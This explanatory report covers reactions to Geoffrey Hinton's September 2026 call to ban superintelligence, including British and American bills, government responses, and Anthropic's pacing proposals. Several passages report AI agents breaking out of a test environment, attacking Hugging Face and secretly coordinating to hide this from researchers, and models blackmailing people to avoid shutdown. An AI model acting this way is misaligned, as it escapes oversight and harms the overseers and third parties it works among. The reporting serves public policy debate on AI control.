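# Reactions to Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 call to ban superintelligence, and whether a ban could work

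## What did Hinton ask governments to do?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leading AI companies are working towards it, and a loose alliance of scientists, campaigners and legislators wants to outlaw it. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence, with public support from Geoffrey Hinton, and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a similar bill in Washington.

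Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026).

Hinton is most concerned about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Legislators who want to prevent it have several options, which headlines often conflate. A prohibition is a legal ban on developing a class of AI system, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. A pause temporarily halts some AI development, typically of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and ends on a set date or once rules are in place. Licensing allows companies to keep building if a regulator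 has given them permission. All of these had advocates that month. Figueiredo (2026) reported that speakers at a parliamentary event on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, asked for licensing of advanced AI and for the government's AI Security Institute to be established in law.

### The statement of 7 September

Hinton's comments appeared that same day. The Russian broadcaster's site Vesti.ru attributes them to The Times in *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества*. The Daily Mail also carried them, in a story InoSMI published in Russian translation as *"Крестный отец ИИ" выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026). Hinton said it would be "very foolish" to develop superintelligence now, while scientists disagree about whether it can be developed safely and kept under control. He said losing control of an AI more intelligent than people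 could be catastrophic and even lead to human extinction.

Neither sentence mentions a ban or addresses a government. The Daily Mail nonetheless reported in its headline that Hinton was calling on the government to ban the development of superintelligent systems. The closest thing to a demand in the body of the article is his remark from the year before that people need to stand up to those in the technology industry who want no regulation of AI.

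Still, the headline has some basis. According to the Daily Mail, Hinton made the statement in support of Sobel's bill, which aims to impose a ban. It seems fair to say that he backed a ban, but not to attribute the draft's contents to him, since he said nothing that day about how long a ban should last, which systems it should cover or who should enforce it.

ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, drafted the bill and published it on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The Daily Mail printed a ControlAI statement alongside Hinton's words, which suggests that his comment was part of the campaign's launch. If so, he had moved closer to the group since late 2025, when The Epoch Times corrected an article that wrongly described him and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer,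 as backers of ControlAI's global campaign.

### What he had already signed, and what the bills add

Hinton had endorsed a prohibition in plainer terms eleven months earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published a short statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named him among the signatories that day. (The copy of the press release on the institute's website is dated 27 March 2026, but the statement is the same.) According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

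In September 2026 Hinton repeated the scientific condition and left out the public one. Little can be concluded from an omission in two sentences, but the conditions are separate. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was controllable but most voters still did not want it, the prohibition would remain under the 2025 wording. The institute published a poll with the statement to show that public consent was missing. According to Hardin's release, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the same survey of 2,000 adults and includes in that 64% both people who wanted to wait for proof of safety and people who wanted an outright ban. The figure is therefore good evidence of unease but does little to show which kind of prohibition Americans prefer.

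The signatories disagreed on what to call their proposal. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bloomberg's headline had called it a ban. Both descriptions are defensible. The proposal would make it illegal to build superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public supported it.

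A statement like this does not need a legal definition, an offence or a regulator, and it leaves open who would decide that a scientific consensus exists. The bills have to specify all of these.

The British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence, which it defines by its danger to national security. It would also restrict "precursors", such as AI that carries out AI research, and require the government to seek an international ban. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills, which come from legislators outside the government, very rarely become law.

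The American bill, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also commit the United States to pursue a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

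The American bill's ban is permanent, and only the accompanying pause has an end, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. That goes well beyond anything Hinton had signed. A scientific consensus on safety would not lift the ban, and Congress would have to repeal it. The purpose clause of the British draft also refers to achieving and maintaining prevention, with no date or condition. Hinton objected to building superintelligence *now*, and his reason would no longer apply once scientists agreed that they could control it.

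### Subgoals and loss of control

Hinton argued that an AI could take control from people even if nobody gave it a malicious instruction. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarised his explanation, which he gave in an interview with The Atlantic on 24 September. People give an AI system a goal, and to reach it the system works out subgoals, intermediate aims that nobody chose for it. Some of these are useful for almost any task. One is survival, because a system cannot finish a job after someone has switched it off. Another is control over its surroundings. Hinton said that an AI much smarter than people will often take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

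He illustrated this with an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and that they probably didn't mean for it to kill them. Greater intelligence therefore removes one danger, that an AI will follow an instruction too literally.

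The remaining danger is that a system can understand exactly what people want and still give it little weight. Hinton complains that present systems' "main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal they have been given. He thinks even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its mission required it. Loss of control therefore covers more than extinction, because people might survive, and even live comfortably, under a system they could no longer overrule.

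In an interview with ABC Radio in Australia, which Wood reported on 14 September, Hinton listed engineered viruses, mass manipulation, and attacks on banks, power and water as some routes to disaster. He then said that such lists miss the point, because the task is to ensure that a superintelligent system never wants to do harm. He likewise told CNN that a "kill switch" would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). The scientific agreement he is waiting for would then have to be about what an AI system is trying to do, which is harder to establish than whether a shutdown command works.

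Hinton puts the risk of AI causing human extinction over the next few decades at 10% to 20%, but he told ABC that experts are estimating on instinct and can honestly say only that the risk is well above 1% and well below 99%. In October, the Guardian asked him about the criticism by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that his figure had no scientific basis. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about precision, because the argument works whether the risk is 5% or 40%. But it leaves out what people would lose by forgoing the technology, which Hinton himself told The Atlantic promises immense benefits, including new medical treatments.

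The evidence is stronger for the early steps of Hinton's argument than for the last one. In safety tests, models have threatened to blackmail people who were about to turn them off, and Hinton adds that models have developed deception. These are examples, in existing models, of the sort of subgoals he describes. The claim that a far more capable system would take control from humanity is an extrapolation, and no test on a weaker model can settle it. Hinton replies that a failed experiment would be the last, because "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

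### What he told the Senate

On 16 September Hinton spoke at a closed briefing for senators of both parties. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), Sanders had convened the briefing, and the other speakers on the programme were Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the summer's most serious AI incident. Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures.

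Hinton then described measures other than a ban. He told The Atlantic that the government needs independent evaluators to test models, and that the comparison that resonated with the senators was to the Food and Drug Administration, which checks the safety of medicines in the United States. He said that "the whole point of regulation is not to stop people developing things" and that it should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

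That remark seems at odds with his support for a prohibition less than three weeks earlier. He was probably distinguishing between AI in general, which the state should test and steer, and superintelligence, which nobody should build until they know how to control it. On that reading, he asked governments for a narrow ban within a broad system of safety regulation. The British draft doesn't fit this distinction perfectly, because its restrictions on precursors would apply to work on systems well short of superintelligence, and the companies doing that work would experience them much like brakes.

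### Why the call came in September

Hinton spoke the day before Sobel introduced his bill in Parliament because his support would attract the most attention then. Sobel had already announced the bill in an article for PoliticsHome, and had pointed out that Britain would chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, which would give it a platform for international talks. ControlAI had the draft ready, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as the first step towards an international agreement.

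Events in July did more to make the audience receptive. OpenAI was training AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in a closed environment. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Their task had been to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Hinton says they also worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they were doing from the human researchers.

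Accounts of the scale differ. Ma describes a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, including "We should obey collective", and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The senator's office does not name Hugging Face, and it may be counting every agent that joined in the messaging, while Ma counts those behind the attack. The office was also promoting a bill, so it presumably quoted the most alarming messages. But the central facts do not depend on its account, and they are close to what Hinton had been warning about. He told the Guardian that a few years earlier, people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to each other as science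 fiction.

The incident is only suggestive evidence for a ban, because the agents were not superintelligent and OpenAI did eventually detect what they had done. But the breach undermined confidence that a leading company could contain the systems it already had. That confidence weakened further on 25 September, when OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which had happened after it added safeguards in response to the July attack.

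On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must slow down how quickly they improve their models. The essay came too late to have prompted Hinton's statement, but Hinton called the warning sensible and repeated in his ABC interview that it would be foolish to build superintelligence before anyone had worked out how to control it.

### Timeline, September to early December 2026

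- **3 September:** Sanders and Casar announce their bill, on the day that OpenAI releases its model Astra, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted.
- **7 September:** ControlAI publishes the British bill, and newspapers carry Hinton's statement.
- **8 September:** Sobel introduces the bill in the House of Commons. The government declines to back it but leaves room for narrower measures, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.
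- **9 September:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigns over the dangers of the technology, an episode that UnHerd (2026) discussed.
- **11 September:** More than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament ask the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, as described by Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.
- **12 September:** Amodei publishes his essay on slowing down.
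- **16 September:** Hinton briefs senators in Washington.
- **23 September:** Sanders unveils the American bill, which Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) covered.
- **25 September:** OpenAI discloses further hacks by its agents.
- **13 October:** The Guardian publishes its interview with Hinton. On the same day he, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists call for an international body on AI containment.
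- **3 November:** The Guardian publishes another interview with Hinton, which Sina's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026) relayed to Chinese readers under a headline about AI tearing society apart.
- **13 November:** Parliament's scheduled date for the second reading of Sobel's bill, the stage at which MPs debate a bill's general principles.

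## How did governments and legislators respond?

By early December 2026, neither the British nor the American government had accepted the case for a ban. British ministers took the danger seriously and, over about three months, moved towards saying that people must always keep control of AI. President Donald Trump dismissed the idea that AI needed guardrails. In both countries, the demand for a ban came from legislators who lacked the votes to pass one. In October, Breese noted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that no country had a law specifically on superintelligence, although there were proposals in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

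### Sobel's speech and the parliamentary letter

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for legislation they want. He presented superintelligence as a threat to national security. He said AI in general could bring "vast benefits", but a superintelligent system would be "an entity in its own right" that could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. One developed in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' account of the speech. He also told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union ten years earlier.

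The difficulty with the security argument is that a system escaping from a data centre in Texas could attack British infrastructure as easily as one escaping in Slough. Sobel had accepted this before he introduced the bill, writing in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a superintelligence would endanger the rest of the world as much as the country that built it. He conceded that his bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but said it would force the government to confront the threat. MLex pointed out that backbenchers often propose bills of this kind to raise awareness. It is therefore fairer to judge Sobel's bill by whether it changed the government's position than by whether it passes.

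In a letter of 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement backed by "a coalition of the willing". Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

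The range of the letter's signatories is more impressive than their number, given that the House of Commons alone has 650 members. Sobel had written in his PoliticsHome article that more than 125 parliamentarians recognised superintelligence as a security threat and supported ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Little more than half that many signed the letter calling for a ban. Some of the others may have had too little time, because ControlAI had published the bill only four days earlier. But the gap suggests that many politicians who want binding rules for AI are not ready to prohibit superintelligence.

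### Why the British government declined

The government had already said on 8 September that a ban was not the "right approach" and that it was exploring narrower action on national security, as Figueiredo reported. It gave no reasons then. Ministers gave some gradually over the following weeks, but these are not very consistent with each other.

The most considered of them was a written statement to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, on 7 September, the day before the bill. It covered incidents over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described agents that had got into real systems they were not supposed to reach. Some had tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

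Narayan then argued that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". All of them arose in testing or development, sometimes after developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and some models continued to act as if they were in a simulation after they had reached the real internet. If so, the remedy is better containment, and a ban looks disproportionate. The government's spending followed the same logic, with £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

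This is a reasonable argument about the agents of 2026, but Sobel's bill is about much more capable systems. Narayan acknowledged that capabilities might advance faster than the techniques for controlling them, and that this could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security. He also noted that the organisations the agents had affected all met their own countries' cyber security standards, which means that prevention depended mainly on the developers.

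The Foreign Office gave another reason. On the day of the letter, Goldsmith asked what discussions the government was holding with other countries about international regulation of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield replied on 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. He said the AI Security Institute shares information with its counterparts abroad, and mentioned an international network, chaired by Britain, on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. He did not mention any negotiation over rules.

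Regulation at the point of use makes sense for diagnostic software in a hospital, where a health regulator understands the setting and the harm. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a dangerous system could escape from its developer's test environment before anyone had used it. The incidents in Narayan's statement all began in such environments.

According to Breese, Narayan said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

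The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the position under English law. The law does not forbid training a model. A developer who uses other people's work without a licence risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but one who owns or licenses the material can train lawfully. Even the lawsuit may fail if the training happens abroad. Getty Images abandoned its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. More fundamentally, copyright law does not limit how capable a system can be, so a company that licensed all its training data could build a superintelligence without infringing anyone's rights.

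Narayan's point about infrastructure is stronger, but it could also support a ban. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, the country would lose very little by banning it, and Sobel could say that this makes Britain a good country to go first. The bill's restrictions on precursors might do more harm. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its researchers could fall under rules on AI research wherever the company keeps its chips. That risk to research would be a better reason for reluctance than copyright.

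By 12 October Narayan sounded less settled. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and said that machines must leave human beings in charge. He also raised probably the best objection to a purely national ban, that developers increasingly distribute capable models openly, so no country can be "an isolated island". A British ban could not keep out a model that anyone can download. But that is a reason to seek an international agreement, as Sobel's bill would require the government to do. In the same speech Narayan described Britain as crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", even though he had recently declared that technology illegal.

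### The second reading

The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but no debate or vote was reported. Most likely, the House never reached the bill. MPs consider private members' bills on a limited number of Fridays, and bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule wait behind those of MPs who won a place in a ballot. When time runs out, a single MP can block an undebated bill by calling "object".

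Sobel can name another date, but the bill would face the same queue. Private members' bills lapse if they haven't passed by the end of the parliamentary session, so this one has almost no chance of becoming law unless the government gives it parliamentary time. Downing Street did not mention the bill when it announced the prime minister's new position on AI on 30 November.

### The business committee and the power to stop a model

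Parliament made more progress through the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group led by the Labour MP Liam Byrne. The committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI on 13 October. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to representatives of the companies. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said that AI companies could not have the "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

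The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The MPs concluded that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident. Voluntary cooperation also leaves open what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

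The committee identified ten gaps and made recommendations on each. Several concern information. The institute has no statutory right of access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and companies have no duty to report incidents. Others concern responsibility, including liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. The MPs also wanted a definition of the risks society is prepared to accept, and thought a government answerable to Parliament should decide this.

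The gap most relevant to a ban is that officials have no specific power to restrict or halt deployment. At present, if they decided that a model was too dangerous to release, they could ask its developer to hold it back but would have no specific power to order it to. Before introducing his bill, Sobel tried to create a similar power by proposing a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to strengthen the defences of essential services. He urged the House of Lords to take up the idea in the autumn.

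A power to stop a model differs from a prohibition mainly because officials have to act first. They would need grounds for concern about a particular model, and the developer could carry on until they intervened. Under a prohibition, nobody could lawfully start building a superintelligence. The difference may be small for a commercial product that a regulator can examine before launch, but it is large for a system that might escape during training, because an order against deployment would come too late. The committee partly addressed this problem by identifying weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models as a separate gap. Strong rules in those areas, together with a power to halt deployment, could achieve much of what a ban would, as long as somebody recognised the danger in time.

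Britain is also better placed to stop deployment than development. The committee noted that most leading models come from companies headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain can control what these companies sell to British customers, but not what they train in their home countries. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download their trained parameters, and the MPs asked for stronger safeguards before such irreversible releases.

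The committee set out five broad approaches, none of which was a ban on superintelligence. They included a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety, on which it invited further evidence. Its members evidently saw a serious problem and wanted legislation, but they preferred regulation to a ban.

### Burnham's "line in the sand"

Burnham used stronger language than any of his ministers. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mostly of the chairs of other Commons committees, and Byrne asked him about the danger of companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham replied that people should see that day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He then read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before.

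The letter came from Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was already happening. Self quoted these passages in *Burnham* (2026).

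In September Narayan had described the same danger as a hypothetical. Twelve weeks later the government's experts considered it a real possibility and doubted that anyone would have much warning. They did not recommend a ban in their letter. But Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientific officer until shortly before Sobel wrote his article, has said the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet.

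Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He said nations should "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He also wrote to the committee that day (Burnham (2026), *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*) and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

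His proposals appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, built on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public understand the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
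- AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Taken literally, Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control would rule out superintelligence for now, because there is no reliable evidence that present techniques can keep control of much more capable systems. That is very close to Hinton's position. In one respect it is closer than Sobel's bill, because the principle would permit a superintelligence that people had learned to control, while the bill has no condition that would end the ban.

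Burnham did not draw that conclusion. His guardrails assume that companies will keep building more powerful systems while experts check them. They set no limit on capability, create no offence, and do not require developers to show they can control a model before they start training it. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, which continues the voluntary arrangement Byrne's committee had criticised twelve days earlier. The legislative change he announced was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, committing the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. Sobel had wanted to use the same bill to give ministers the power to shut down dangerous AI.

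Burnham came closest to proposing a prohibition when he addressed automated AI research. He said Britain would use its G20 year to try to ensure human control "at every level" of AI development, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An agreement that no AI system may design its successor without people directing the work would close one route to superintelligence and overlap with the restrictions on precursors in Sobel's bill. But "human control" could also mean an engineer approving results he no longer understands. Burnham's principle is based on the same reasoning as the campaigners' proposal, but it commits nobody to stopping until someone defines the term in a way an inspector could test.

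It is hard to say how much of this Sobel can take credit for. Byrne wrote that his committee's report had set out many of the principles that Burnham picked up, and the institute's letter was the immediate prompt. A cyberattack had also just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled it.

### The Sanders-Casar bill in a Republican Congress

The American bill was even less likely to pass. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, wrote it with Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Republicans controlled Congress and had struggled to agree even on much milder rules, according to Fortune. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to make progress because it conflicted with the Trump administration's support for AI development. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote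 in both chambers. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The progressive Democrats behind the ban were also thinking about elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said in Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. November's midterms were weeks away, and possible contenders for the presidency in 2028 were already publishing plans for AI. Some of the best-known contenders chose regulation. Maryland governor Wes Moore announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders unveiled his bill. California governor Gavin Newsom had signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. A ban therefore looks like the position of the party's progressive wing, and other leading Democrats had not adopted it.

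The bill's severity may have made it harder to support. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compared this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw.

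There is little evidence of Republican support for a ban. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and senators of both parties attended the briefing where Hinton spoke. Their attendance shows that concern about AI crosses party lines in Washington, but not that Republicans would vote for a ban. The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026) mistakenly called Casar a Republican, which would have made the bill bipartisan from the start.

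Trump opposed measures much weaker than a ban. He resisted calls for more government oversight even when they came from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He prioritised winning the AI race against China. The Associated Press put the budget of the federal counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

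That centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name reflects another of Trump's decisions, announced at the United Nations General Assembly in September, to rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence". This could make a ban harder to argue for. Campaigners use the word for a system that does not yet exist and that people might not be able to control. If the government uses it for AI in general, many voters will think that a ban on superintelligence would include their chatbot.

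### Public opinion

Voters may be more sympathetic to a ban than their governments, but the polling is not precise enough to show by how much. The best-known figure is still the 64% from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which combines respondents who wanted an outright ban with those who would wait for proof of safety. Only the first group clearly agrees with the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill. The survey also predates the Hugging Face attack and both bills.

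The Associated Press's report on the American bill cited a more recent poll showing that Americans had grown more worried over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. That worry may make voters more hostile to AI companies in general, but people can object to a data centre's use of water and electricity without having any view on superintelligence. Pollsters would learn more by asking people to choose between a permanent ban, a ban until scientists agree on safety, and licensing, after telling them which medicines and other benefits each option might delay.

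## How did AI companies and their staff respond?

The heads of several leading AI companies agreed in September that AI was advancing dangerously fast, but none is reported to have backed a ban. They wanted to keep building AI, but more slowly and under rules that would also apply to their competitors. Some of their employees went further and endorsed the American bill.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the fullest response. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Nvidia do not appear to have responded publicly to either bill. That is weak evidence of their views, because companies often lobby in private.

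### What Amodei proposed

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models. Two developments had persuaded him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were becoming able to build their successors. He thought companies should pursue this process, known as recursive self-improvement, "very carefully, if at all". The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

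Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because he thought researchers could not have used the time. Studying the models of that time for signs of deception was, in his view, like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

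His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, from organisations such as the non-profit METR, much the same access as its employees. They check training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
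3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, gives more detail on these steps. Evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could redact confidential material, but the evaluators could say publicly when a redaction mattered. For the second step, Amodei wanted every American frontier lab to be regulated, so that none would lose business by slowing down. He also wanted a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

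He preferred limits based on capability "checkpoints". For example, a model that could break out of common sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing, would need certified alignment properties before release. He thought companies could game a cap on compute or on their use of AI in research more easily than these checkpoints.

He thought an international ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, but that it would be hard to give a global testing body any power. He thought a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War's SALT agreements on nuclear arms, was just about possible, and that a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

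The checkpoint in that example would not have prevented the incident that worried him, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before any release. Embedded evaluators might have noticed it sooner, but Amodei says their role is to verify, report and assess, and does not mention a power to stop a training run.

### How pacing differs from a prohibition

Pacing limits how fast companies improve AI, while a prohibition limits what they can build. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company could eventually build superintelligence under his plan if it passed every checkpoint, but the Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban it from doing so.

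The burden of proof differs too. Under the statement Hinton signed in 2025, nobody would build superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believed companies could build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic would therefore carry on by default and decide for itself when the evidence was bad enough to stop. If Hinton is right that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, Amodei's confidence is not a good enough reason to proceed.

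He also came closest to answering the campaigners in the November essay. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great. His position rules out the American bill's pause on advanced AI. His reasoning applies less fully to a ban on superintelligence alone, because people could still use less powerful AI to look for new medicines.

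Amodei's argument about authoritarian states applies to a narrow ban, but it also limits his own plan. According to Parekh, he thinks democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and he wants to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips out of China.

In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. The limit on recursive self-improvement comes closest to a prohibition. It partly overlaps with the British draft's restrictions on AI that carries out AI research, but would delay that work rather than restrict it.

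### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic changed its plans. By the end of November, evaluators were working inside the company and Amodei had announced a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

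Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the shorter wait. He had earlier compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. After reading the second essay, he raised the driver's reduced speed from 50 km/h to 85.

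Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that the critical level of capability is still six generations of Claude away once recursive self-improvement takes off. A voluntary 14-day wait for each generation would then add at most 84 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei asked for in September. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is within that range. Both delays would probably be shorter in practice, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

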